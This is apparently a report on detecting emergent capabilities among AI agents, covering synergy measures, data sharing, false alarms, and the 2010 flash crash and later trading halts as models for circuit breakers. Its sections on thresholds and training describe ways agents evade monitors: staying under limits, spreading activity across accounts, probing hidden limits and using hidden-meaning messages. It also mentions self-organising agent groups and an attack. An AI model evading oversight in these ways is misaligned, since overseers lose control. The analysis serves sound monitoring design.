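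A plausible indicator can have no forecasting value. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulated 240 economies in which AI agents manage people's investments, and compared ways to forecast how far the agents' synchronised selling would push down prices. The concentration of model providers, a common worry because many agents may run on the same few models, had no forecasting value, with an R² of −0.01. (An R² of 1 means a perfect forecast, and 0 means one no better than always guessing the average.) An index based on the agents' combined trades, market volatility and the effect of trades on prices reached 0.56. These were simulated markets, and synchronised selling is an emergent behaviour rather than a capability, but the result is still a good reason to test an indicator against outcomes before relying on it.

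### Measuring synergy

Graphs and activity counts don't show whether agents achieve anything by being connected. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) proposes a stricter test. Under this test, a group's behaviour is emergent only if the agents together carry synergistic information, or synergy, which is information about an outcome that none of them carries alone.

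Information theory measures information in bits. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The information that two agents carry about an outcome divides into four parts:

total = redundant + unique to the first + unique to the second + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either agent, and unique information from only one. The standard example of synergy is exclusive-or, a rule that outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match.

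| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose all four rows are equally likely. If the first input is 1, the output is still equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the first input alone gives 0 bits of information about the output. The same is true of the second. Together, the two inputs determine the output and give 1 bit, all of it synergistic. A monitor that studied each input separately, however carefully, would find no relationship between either one and the output.

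Most real cases are less extreme. Suppose a purchase needs a login from one agent and a company card from another, and each is independently available half the time. Knowing whether the login is available gives 0.31 bits of information about whether the purchase can go ahead, and so does knowing whether the card is available. Knowing both gives 0.81 bits. One common rule sets the redundant part equal to the smaller of the two individual figures, here 0.31, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. The choice of rule matters because there are only three equations for the four unknown parts. Researchers have proposed several rules, some based on incompatible requirements, and Riedl and Rosas don't think any one rule is best for every purpose.

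### Riedl's guessing game

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) tried these measures on groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1. Each agent proposed a whole number, and the group won if the ten numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many others there were, and learned after each round only whether the total was too high or too low. Groups do badly at this game when their agents all respond the same way. If every agent lowers its number by the same amount, the total falls below the target, then they all raise their numbers and it swings back above.

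Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules of the game. In the second, each agent also received a persona, with details such as a name, an occupation and personality traits. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do.

One of the tests asks whether the group's total error in one round predicts its error in the next better than the members' separate guesses do:

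score = I(group now; group next) − [I(agent 1 now; group next) + … + I(agent 10 now; group next)]

Here I(x; y) is the number of bits that x gives about y. A score above zero indicates synergy. To rule out chance, Riedl compared the scores with those from shuffled versions of the same data. In a second test, Riedl looked for synergy between pairs of agents.

Both tests found synergy in all three conditions, but how well the groups coordinated varied by condition. The guesses of three agents, taken together, helped to predict the group's next error only when agents were instructed to think about others. Agents in those groups also settled most clearly into different roles, with some consistently guessing lower than others. Three other models, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3, gave broadly similar results, while the smaller Llama 3.1 8B mostly failed to break out of the back-and-forth.

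These results pose three problems for a monitor. First, synergy was present even in the plain groups, which were poorly coordinated. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, though groups with more of both did better, and the three conditions had about the same overall success rate. An alarm triggered by synergy would therefore have gone off for groups that were making no progress.

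Second, the evidence comes from pooling many groups. On the first test, only about 3.5% of individual groups had scores that were significant at the 5% level, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The pooled results were far too strong to be due to chance, but a monitor usually has to judge a single group, and this test could hardly ever have provided grounds for doing that.

Third, the groups had no capability that a single agent lacks. A single agent that chose the total itself could find any target from 1 to 1,000 in at most ten guesses by halving the range each time, and Riedl doesn't claim that the groups outperformed a lone agent. The experiment shows that synergy exists among language model agents and that a line of instruction can change how they coordinate, but it doesn't show that synergy indicates what a group can do.

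Larger groups are harder to test because the number of separate parts grows so fast that a full calculation becomes impractical with six or more agents. Riedl and Rosas list shortcuts, such as measuring only selected parts, averaging over small subsets, or calculating a single figure for the balance between synergy and redundancy. A computer could easily check all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 agents, but checking pairs can miss synergy that only appears in larger groups. If exclusive-or has three inputs, for example, any two of them give 0 bits about the output and all three give 1. Riedl's first test can detect synergy in groups of any size, but it subtracts shared information once for every agent that has it. If ten agents all carry the same 0.2 bits, the test subtracts 2 bits and may hide real synergy, which is a serious weakness in a market where many agents run on the same model.

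These measures also need repeated observations of the same agents and a clear record of the outcome. Riedl had both, because the groups played repeated rounds towards a known target. A, B, C and D might work together on only one job. I think synergy is most useful for now as a research tool and a precise statement of what to look for, and is a long way from being a practical alarm.

### Who could see enough?

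Every method so far assumes that somebody has the data. Five kinds of party see a different part of the oak purchase.

| Party | What it could see | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | What goes into and comes out of its model, for every agent that uses its servers | Agents on other developers' models, or on models that operators run themselves |
| Marketplace | Listings, and any jobs and messages that pass through its platform | Work arranged elsewhere, such as C's handover to E |
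| Payment network | Who paid whom, when and how much | Unpaid help, and usually the purpose of the work |
| Registry | Which agents and tools exist, and perhaps who looked them up | Everything that happens after the lookup |
| Deploying organisation | Its own agent's complete record | Everything beyond its agent's direct contacts |

Model developers may have the best view, because a few of them serve a large part of the market. Kohli cites figures that put three providers' share of businesses' spending on models at 88%. If operators chose their models independently and in proportion to that spending, all four agents in a chain would use models from these three providers about 60% of the time (0.88⁴). But the three are competitors and would have to combine records of their customers' work. Each would also see mostly innocent fragments, as the stronger model's operator would have in Jones and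 colleagues' tests.

The alternative is for operators to share their logs. If 60% of them do, and a chain involves four independent operators, the chance that all four share is

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.13, or 13%.

To see 90% of such chains in full, about 97% of operators would have to take part.

The monitor's task is easier if it needs to know only who passed work to whom. Both ends of a connection usually log it, so the monitor misses a handover only when both operators refuse to share their logs. If 60% of operators share, the monitor could see all three handovers in about 65% of four-operator chains. It would know the structure of those chains but not everything that happened inside them. Both figures also assume that operators decide independently. A group with something to hide would choose partners that don't share, so the chains that matter most would probably be the least visible.

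Reid and colleagues report that open environments have no platform between participants, so there is no natural point from which to monitor them and no operator to do it. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes a full system of institutions for an economy of agents, including monitoring of individual agents and pairs, but acknowledges that even this design has no way to search the wider graph for groups that are forming.

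### Ten thousand false alarms

Suppose a monitor did have all the data, in a marketplace that handles 10 million chains of work a day, 10 of them dangerous. If it caught all 10 and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in a thousand would be real. If a person needed 15 minutes to check each alarm, the marketplace would need over 300 people working eight-hour days.

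Reviewers would probably not check very well. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers facing endless approval requests come to trust the machine and approve by reflex. They recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known bad cases among the real ones to measure how many the reviewers catch. Planted cases are especially valuable here because, with only 10 dangerous chains a day, nobody would otherwise know how many the system was missing.

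A second check that wrongly confirms 1% of the false alarms it receives would cut the 10,000 to 100. Adding it also means missing more dangerous chains. If each check catches 90% of them, the two together catch 81%, or about eight of the 10. This assumes that the checks make unrelated mistakes, which may not be true of two copies of one model.

It may be better to watch fewer chains. Suppose that 100,000 of the 10 million use an especially sensitive tool, such as one that can move large sums of money, and that eight of the 10 dangerous chains are among them. A monitor with the same 0.1% error rate would produce about 100 false alarms a day along with eight real ones. It would not check the other two dangerous chains. That is probably a reasonable trade, as long as someone keeps the list of sensitive tools up to date.

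### Staying just below the threshold

Agents and operators can adapt to any threshold they know about. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below fixed limits, for example by spacing out their transactions. An operator can also stay below a limit by spreading activity across more accounts. If an alarm triggers when an agent makes 1,000 calls an hour, 500 agents can each make 900, for a total of 450,000 calls an hour, without triggering it.

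Tomašev and colleagues reply that some triggers should be hidden and change over time, much as a company doesn't know which transactions its auditors will examine. Reid and colleagues also want to hide the triggers for limits on shared resources from the agents. Secrecy alone won't last, because an operator can experiment. If a fixed limit is between 0 and 1,000 calls a minute, and the operator can tell when it has crossed it, the halving method that solves Riedl's game can find the limit in ten tests. Changing the limit at random makes those tests much less useful. It also causes problems for honest operators, who can't design their agents to follow a rule they don't know and can't easily dispute a decision based on it.

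Nor does uncertainty necessarily deter agents. The July attackers' mistaken belief that a scorer would read their transcripts didn't make them behave.

A developer can make the problem worse by training agents to score well on the monitor. Reid and colleagues warn that this rewards evasion, which could include messages with hidden meanings, and they advise keeping the monitor's scores out of training. Efficiency alone may also lead agents to drift into shorthand that people can't read. Measures based on who contacted whom would be less affected by this than measures based on reading the messages.

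### Pooling data without exposing clients

Operators might share more if they could do so without revealing their clients' business. Kohli proposes that investment platforms do this by combining their figures through secure aggregation. Suppose three platforms have net sales of 40, 25 and 10. They agree on random numbers that add up to zero, say 7, −3 and −4, and each adds one of these to its own figure. They report 47, 22 and 6. The supervisor adds these up and gets the correct total of 75, but doesn't learn what any one platform sold. The system then adds a little random noise to the total, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody can work out from it whether a particular client traded.

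The noise matters less as the number of clients grows. Kohli used the combined figures to estimate how many independent decision-makers the agents were equivalent to. At the strictest privacy setting, the estimate's typical error was 0.2% with 100,000 clients and 0.002% with 10 million. Alarms were more sensitive to the noise, which at that setting caused false alarms on an extra 23% of days with 100,000 clients but none with 10 million. A small marketplace would have to accept weaker privacy or average its figures over longer periods.

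Pooled sums could help a supervisor detect emergent behaviour across a whole market, but not the emergent capability of a small group. If millions of agents start selling at once, the total changes dramatically, but ten dangerous chains among 10 million don't change it noticeably. A total also can't show that C passed work to E. To detect such a capability, somebody would have to match records job by job, which exposes far more about each client.

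### Methods tried outside simulations

Reid and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that no infrastructure existed to run interaction-graph analysis or synergy measures across an open environment. Riedl tested real language models, but in a laboratory game, and Kohli's pooled figures came from a simulated market.

Simpler methods have worked on real markets. Online marketplaces look for fake accounts and reviews by comparing account details and behaviour. The same comparisons could help show that 500 agents belong to one owner. Prices can also reveal emergent behaviour. Reid and colleagues cite work by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no direct way to communicate and weren't language models. The researchers could find the effect without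 seeing inside the algorithms because they had prices from before and after the change.

Reid and colleagues describe a case of watching agents on the open internet. Sage has run the AI Village for more than a year with advanced agents that have lasting memories and can act online. The agents set up a public page where strangers' agents could contact them, revised its rules when contacts went badly, and listed themselves in agent registries. Sage can study its own agents closely, but it doesn't have the same access to the agents they meet.

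No method in this section is known to have detected the two groups of OpenAI agents that organised themselves in 2026. The victim noticed the July attack, and outside researchers found the messages on the German wiki.

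## What happened in the 2010 flash crash, and what did regulators build afterwards?

Stock markets faced a similar problem more than a decade before AI agents did. On 6 May 2010, trading programs belonging to many different firms pushed US share prices down by 5–6% in a few minutes and back up almost as quickly, with no news to explain the fall or the recovery. No firm had designed its program to do this, so the "flash crash" is a well-documented case of emergent behaviour. The rules that followed are an obvious model for halting AI agents automatically, though they may not work in agent marketplaces.

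### The afternoon of 6 May

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. Each contract was worth about $55,000, and all traded on one exchange, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). SPY, a fund that people trade like a share, follows the same index. If the E-mini becomes cheaper than SPY, traders called arbitrageurs buy the E-mini and sell SPY. Their trades pull the two prices back together, so a fall in one market quickly spreads to the other.

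Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) for futures, investigated the crash together. Nearly all of this timeline comes from their staffs' summary, most of which MarketWatch reproduced in *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

| Eastern time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion |
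| 2:41 to 2:44 | High-frequency traders, who have built up about 3,300 contracts, sell about 2,000 of them, and the E-mini and SPY each fall about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The same traders pass contracts among themselves, and the E-mini falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | An automatic safeguard at the CME pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then climbs |
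| 2:46 to 2:50 | Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fall from $39.98 to one cent and return to $39.51 |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |
| 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

Investors were already worried about Greek government debt that day, and by 2:30 the value of waiting orders to buy E-minis had dropped from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. The fund company, later identified as Waddell & Reed, could have given its sale to a broker or had staff enter the orders by hand. It chose a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. In an earlier sale of at least this size, the company had mixed manual trading with programs that considered price, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell, compared with about 20 minutes this time.

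### How selling produced more selling

The volume rule was meant to keep the program inconspicuous, since a large sale should disturb a busy market less. But volume measures how often contracts change hands, which can be high even when few people want to keep them.

High-frequency traders are firms whose programs buy and sell within seconds and avoid holding much. If one of these firms buys a contract from the fund company and sells it to a second, which sells it to a third, trading volume rises by three contracts, even though only one has entered the market and nobody has decided to keep it. Suppose other trading is steady at 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the fund company's program sells changes hands six times within the minute, counting the first sale.

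| Minute | Program sells | Total volume |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 15,400 |
| 2 | 1,386 | 18,316 |
| 3 | 1,648 | 19,891 |
| Eventually | 1,957 | 21,739 |

The program sells more than twice as fast, in response to volume it caused. If each contract changed hands twelve times, every 100 contracts the program sold in one minute would lead it to sell 108 in the next (100 × 12 × 0.09), and the pace would keep rising until the order ran out.

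In the fifteen seconds before the trading pause, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Waiting orders to buy had fallen to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, so small sales had large effects on the price. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for the CME, said the price dropped 12.75 points, a little over 1%, in about half a second when several participants sold a total of 1,100 contracts.

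That drop triggered the CME's safeguard, which pauses trading when a chain of automatic sell orders would push the price beyond a set range, six points for the E-mini. Traders can still add, change or cancel orders during the pause. The five-second pause was long enough for some sellers to withdraw and some buyers to return.

Some shares kept falling after the E-mini had started to recover. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move, so that staff could check what was happening. The staff wondered whether the prices were errors, whether exchanges would cancel the trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Each firm had good reason to wait, but so many waited at once that some shares had no real buyers. Orders to sell at any price were then matched with "stub quotes", offers to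 buy at absurd prices such as one cent, which firms posted only because they had to quote something. More than three minutes after the E-mini's recovery began, Accenture's shares hit one cent.

The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities because their prices were at least 60% away from the 2:40 p.m. prices. Trades below that threshold stood, so anyone who had sold at 59% below the 2:40 price took the loss. Traders told the investigators that not knowing which trades would stand had made them less willing to buy.

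### What caused it?

The SEC and CFTC staffs attributed the crash mainly to the combination of a nervous market and the fund company's program. Their trading figures support this. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors reducing their holdings sold over 80,000 contracts, while investors buying to hold bought about 50,000. The program accounted for 35,000 of the sales. Without it, and if everyone else had traded the same way, these investors would have bought more contracts than they sold.

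The firms in between could not absorb the difference of 30,000 contracts either. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records that identified every account trading the E-mini. They classified 16 of more than 15,000 accounts as high-frequency traders, and a much larger group of slower intermediaries as market makers. The two groups together never held more than 6,000 contracts on any of the four days in the study.

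The CME and the fund company, Waddell & Reed, both objected. Waddell & Reed pointed out that it had made only about 1% of the day's trades, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*. In a reply quoted by Misunderstood Finance (2010), the CME said the company made under 5% of sales in the last three and a half minutes of the fall. These percentages can mislead because the total includes all the contracts that traders were passing around. By the staffs' figures, the program made about 44% of the net sales by investors who were reducing their holdings.

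The timing of the program's sales is a better objection to blaming the crash on their size alone. The program had sold 35,000 contracts when trading paused, and it sold the other 40,000 in the next six minutes, while prices were rising. It sold about two and a half times as fast during the recovery as during the fall. The size of the sale therefore can't explain the crash without the disappearance of the buyers.

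Menkveld and Yueshen suggest that a breakdown in arbitrage between markets caused that disappearance, because a seller in one market could no longer reach the buyers in the others. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices for the same shares on different exchanges stopped matching just before the crash, and that the first shares to show this were the first to crash. At the worst point, the E-mini was more than 1% cheaper than SPY. Menkveld and Yueshen estimate that this cost the fund company between $98.6 million and $229.8 million, so the company was harmed by the crash it was suspected of causing. The order of events suggests that their explanation is right, but arbitrageurs may have stopped because they could already see trouble coming.

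High-frequency traders attracted much of the public blame. Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded in a draft of *The Flash Crash* that these traders had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The later version emphasises that their trading was related to price changes in the same way during the crash as on the three previous days. In both periods, they tended to buy just before prices rose and sell just before prices fell. The two findings are compatible because a trading pattern that does little damage in a calm market can do a lot when buyers are scarce. A supervisor who compared each of these firms with its own past behaviour would have found little unusual.

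In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from London, with contributing to the crash by "spoofing", or placing large orders with no intention of trading so that other people will react to them. His sell orders made it appear that many more people wanted to sell. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, examined the E-mini's orders at intervals of a thousandth of a second and judged it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. His orders were too far from the current price to execute, and imbalances at that distance had almost no effect on later prices. They found the staffs' explanation consistent with the data. They acknowledged that some firm's program may have reacted to distant orders, which nobody can rule out without seeing the programs. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016 and was later sentenced to a year of home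 confinement, but his plea didn't settle what caused the crash.

Even the reason for the recovery is in doubt. CME Group (2010) credited its five-second pause, and the timing fits very well. Aldrich and colleagues offer another explanation, which they call preliminary. Reports of SPY trades reached the public later and later as the crash developed. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports were marked as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they finally knew which prices were old. The SEC and CFTC staffs didn't think that data delays were the main cause of the crash.

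### Who had to do what

On 10 June 2010, five weeks after the crash and while the argument continued, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. Permanent rules took longer and spread responsibility across several kinds of firm.

| Responsible party | Duty | In force |
|---|---|---|
| US brokers | Check every order against limits on size, price and credit before it reaches an exchange | 2011 |
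| US stock exchanges | Prevent trades outside a moving price band, and pause a share that stays at its edge | 2013 |
| All US share markets together | Stop trading if the S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% in a day | 2013 |
| European trading firms | Have a kill switch that cancels all their outstanding orders at once | 2018 |
| US futures exchanges | Apply risk controls to all electronic orders and report serious disruptions promptly | Adopted 2020 |
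| US exchanges and brokers | Report orders and trades to a consolidated audit trail | Adopted 2012, in stages |

The broker rule ended "naked access", in which a client's program sent orders to an exchange under a broker's name with no check by the broker. The broker must control the checks itself and can't leave them to the client, whose program may be at fault.

The price bands prevent one-cent sales like Accenture's, so the exchanges should have much less to cancel afterwards. For a large company's share, the band is normally 5% on either side of the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes.

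In its 2013 *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments*, the CFTC listed the controls that firms and exchanges already used and asked what else was necessary. It did not adopt the futures rules in the table until seven years later. Those rules made the exchanges responsible for choosing suitable controls.

These measures did not cover every market where programs trade quickly. Kirilenko and colleagues, writing for LSE, mention a similar event in US government bonds in October 2014, and the pound had a flash crash in October 2016.

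### The audit trail in 2026

Investigators took nearly five months to publish their full report, partly because share trading was spread across about a dozen exchanges and many private venues, each with its own records. GRIP's *CAT might not have nine lives* traces the Consolidated Audit Trail to the crash. The trail is a single database of orders for US shares and options. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build it, and brokers began reporting to it in 2020.

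The Consolidated Audit Trail has been expensive. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) gives an estimated annual operating cost of $55.8 million in 2016, a 2025 budget of over $248 million and a 2026 budget of about $156 million after cuts. Exchanges and brokers have argued for years over who should pay. In July 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding plan as arbitrary but left the database running (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The court objected mainly that the SEC hadn't justified letting exchanges pass their share on to brokers. According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*, the replacement splits the cost of each trade equally among the exchange or other self-regulatory body, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker.

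That hasn't ended the litigation. In February 2026, the SEC refused to immediately stop the trail's operators from spending fees collected under the old plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities have since challenged another SEC order in the same appeals court. SIFMA's *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026) supports their petition and request to suspend the order, and the Cato Institute (2026) also filed a brief supporting them.

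Critics also object to the database on privacy grounds. The association's president called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and the SEC permanently ended the reporting of personal details to it earlier in 2026 (Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). In April, the SEC (2026) asked for comments on whether to change the whole system. On 20 November it proposed to take the trail over from the exchanges, run it directly and pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that Nasdaq, Cboe, Citadel and SIFMA, which had fought over the cost, all support public funding. Comments are due by 25 January 2027, and the current system stays in place until the SEC adopts a final rule.

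The trail would have helped investigators explain the collapse of individual shares in 2010, but much less its origin, because it covers shares and options, while the fund company's program sold futures. Differences between firms' clocks could also make it hard to tell which of two firms acted first. Under the proposal, most firms' clocks must be within 50 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) of official time, so two firms' clocks could differ by 100. High-frequency programs react within a few milliseconds, and the last plunge in the E-mini took about 500.

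### Knight Capital

The broker rule had been in force for about a year when it failed to prevent one of the best-known accidents in automated trading. On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a large US broker, started using new software for its customers' orders. The SEC found that a technician had copied the new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still held a function that nobody had used for years, and the new software used the same signal that had once switched that function on.

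The old function split large orders into small ones and sent them out, but its count of how much it had already bought or sold no longer worked, so it kept sending more. While handling 212 customer orders, Knight made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second, and lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff then made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old function on those as well. Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but the limit wasn't connected to the system that sent the orders. The SEC fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the broker rule.

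Knight took 45 minutes to stop the trading, even though it owned every relevant log, server and switch. A European-style kill switch would have reduced the losses if someone had pressed it early, but it cancels only orders that have not yet been executed. Knight would still have had to keep most of the shares it had already bought, because the exchanges cancelled trades in just six stocks.

### How the halts performed

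The price bands had their hardest test on 24 August 2015, when worries about China sent US shares sharply lower at the opening. SEC staff counted 1,278 halts in 471 shares and funds, or nearly three each. Many were in funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders price such a fund by adding up the prices of its holdings, so they had to guess when some of those shares were halted or hadn't opened. Traders cut back their trading, the funds fell further, and more halts followed. Some funds reopened at a poor price and hit the edge of a new band almost at once. The bands prevented one-cent trades, but halts that made sense for each security interfered with one another. The exchanges later changed how halted securities reopen, to allow more time to find enough buyers and sellers.

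The market-wide halt first operated in its current form in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

| Date | Time of halt | Fall by the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | 9.5% |
| 16 March | Almost immediately after the 9:30 opening | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | 5.2% |

An industry working group judged that the halts had worked as intended and calmed trading. Trading resumed in an orderly way, and the index never reached the second threshold of 13%. But on three of the four days, the index closed below its level at the halt. Investors in 2020 had a real reason to sell, and a 15-minute halt didn't change that. A pause is more useful when prices have moved for no reason, as in 2010.

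### When the halt itself causes selling

China's experience with a market-wide breaker was much worse. The breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. It stopped trading for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, moved by 5%, and closed the market for the day if the index moved by 7%. The index crossed both thresholds on the first day and again on 7 January, when the market was open for only about a quarter of an hour in total. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening.

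| | Trading time for the first 5% fall | Trading time from 5% to 7% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2016 | About 130 minutes | About 6 minutes |
| 7 January 2016 | About 12 minutes | About 2 minutes |

On 4 January, prices fell roughly nine times as fast after the first halt as before it, and on 7 January more than twice as fast. China's regulator blamed a "magnet effect", in which traders rush to sell because they expect the market to close.

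The risk of a market closure can make funds rush to sell. Suppose a fund needs cash, and selling everything now would cost 1% more than selling gradually over the afternoon. If the fund waits and the market closes first, the delay will cost it 4%. The expected cost of waiting is 4% times the chance of a closure, so the fund should sell now if it thinks that chance is above 25%. Its sale lowers the price, which makes a closure more likely and may lead the next fund to put the chance above 25% and sell too.

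The United States had a similar episode on 27 October 1997, under an older rule. The Dow took about five hours to fall 350 points, which triggered a half-hour halt. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, and the market closed early. Neither case proves that the approaching closure caused the faster selling, because people may have kept selling for the reasons they already had. In China, a ban on sales by large shareholders was also about to expire and the currency was weakening. But the regulator's explanation fits the acceleration, and the gap of only two percentage points gave traders little time to think.

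March 2020 is weaker evidence for either side, because three of the four halts came within about five minutes of the opening, too soon to see much of a rush, and the next threshold was another six percentage points away.

The length of a halt also matters. If being locked out cost the fund in the example above only 0.1%, selling early at a cost of 1% would never be worthwhile, even if the halt were certain. This may be why the CME's five-second pause in 2010 did not cause a rush to sell ahead of it. Traders also had little chance to see the pause coming, since the final drop that triggered it lasted about half a second.

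## Would circuit breakers work among AI agents?

A circuit breaker could probably help a single marketplace cope with a sudden flood of activity. It would do much less against a dangerous capability that develops quietly, and nobody can currently operate a breaker across platforms.

Agent markets resemble financial markets in ways that make automatic halts attractive. Programs act faster than people can follow, one agent's actions become signals for others, and many agents run on the same few models. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a warning from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, that shared models and data sources can make institutions behave alike.

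Reid and colleagues describe how an ordinary consumer market could become unstable in this way. One energy supplier cuts its price slightly, and agents shopping for thousands of households all switch to it. The supplier raises its price in response to the surge, so the agents all switch to whichever supplier is now cheapest, and that supplier then raises its price too.

A compulsory delay, one of the controls they suggest, could calm this market. Suppose 100,000 agents try to switch within a minute to a supplier that can take on 10,000 customers a day. If a rule spreads the switches at random over ten days, the supplier can accept each day's arrivals. It can also change its price after the first day, while 90,000 agents still have time to reconsider.

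### What an exchange has that agents lack

The resemblance is weaker when it comes to the things that make a halt possible.

| | Stock exchange | Agent marketplace | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something to watch | A price for every share, updated constantly | Calls, payments and job results on its own platform | No shared measure |
| Somewhere to stop it | The exchange can stop matching orders | The platform can hold listings, messages and payments | No single place |
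| Known members | Brokers and trading firms | Account holders, sometimes with verified owners | Only agents that choose to identify themselves |
| Ways to undo actions | The exchange can cancel trades | Refunds and cancellations, if the terms allow them | Whatever the two parties agree |
| Authority to halt | Rules approved by a regulator | A contract with its members | None over strangers |

An exchange can halt trading because trades happen only when its computers match a buyer with a seller. A marketplace has similar power over whatever passes through its platform. If agent A hired agent C through a marketplace that carries their messages and payments, the marketplace could hold those messages and payments. But once A and C have each other's addresses, they may be able to continue working together outside the marketplace.

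Cancellation is also less useful among agents. The furniture company might get its money back for the oak, but if an agent has sent a customer list to another company, nobody can be sure of recovering every copy.

Even stock exchanges needed a regulator to coordinate their trading halts. In 2010, many shares kept falling after the futures exchange had paused trading, and a regulator with authority over all the share markets later made them halt together. Agent marketplaces have no equivalent regulator.

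The most important difference is that a price crash is visible behaviour, whereas a new capability may cause no disturbance. In the earlier example, a better orchestrator raised a team's success rate from 8% to 56%, which cuts the average number of attempts per finished job from about 12 to fewer than two. The team would produce less traffic as it became more capable, so a breaker set to trip on heavy traffic would be less likely to trip.

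A pause also achieves less among AI agents than in a financial market. In 2010, a five-second pause may have been enough for buyers to return, because prices had fallen for no good reason. A group of agents that can break into a company before a 15-minute pause can still do it afterwards. The pause helps only if somebody uses the time to work out what the group can do and to separate its members.

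### Slow, isolate, pause, restart

Tomašev and colleagues propose a breaker with several levels, so that a small problem doesn't shut down a whole market. Their proposals for breakers and emergency controls fit together roughly as follows:

1. Automatic monitoring picks up one of the warning signs described earlier, such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents.
2. The market raises transaction costs or limits the rate of calls for the fastest agents, or for one part of the market.
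3. If a group appears to have crossed a capability threshold, the market quarantines its agents and restricts their resources.
4. In an emergency, the market disables especially risky functions, such as tools that let agents modify themselves, or pauses all non-essential activity.
5. The system refers the anomaly for analysis, and full activity resumes once somebody has classified it and, if necessary, contained it.

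Higher transaction costs work best against spam. At 0.1p per call, B's forty searches in the oak purchase would cost 4p, and an agent that made a million calls would pay £1,000. But the agents behind the July attack on Hugging Face could have sent all 70,000 of their messages and files for £70. A fee high enough to deter them would also deter a lot of honest work.

Quarantine is better suited to emergent capability because it cuts the connections that produce the capability. If D can no longer exchange work with A, B and C, the group loses its programmer. The marketplace could block only those connections and let D go on serving other customers, but it could not take back a program that D had already delivered.

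Tomašev and colleagues also suggest permanent barriers between parts of a market. For example, agents that run code could reach agents that hold data only through a slow, monitored gateway. The gateway would provide a place to intervene, but it would delay every legitimate job that combines data with code, including the oak purchase.

The case for several levels is strongest when alarms are often wrong. Suppose a dangerous group would do £20 million of damage, and a general pause would prevent all of it but cost honest users £1 million. The pause is worthwhile only if the alarm has at least a 5% chance of being right. A rate limit that costs £10,000 and prevents half the damage needs only a 0.1% chance. The monitor described earlier, with about a thousand false alarms for every real one, would be barely accurate enough to justify the rate limit and far too inaccurate to justify the pause.

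A general pause also requires a list of essential activities, drawn up in advance. An agent that orders oak can wait, but perhaps not one that books urgent medical appointments. Operators would have good reason to describe their own agents as essential, so somebody else would have to check the list.

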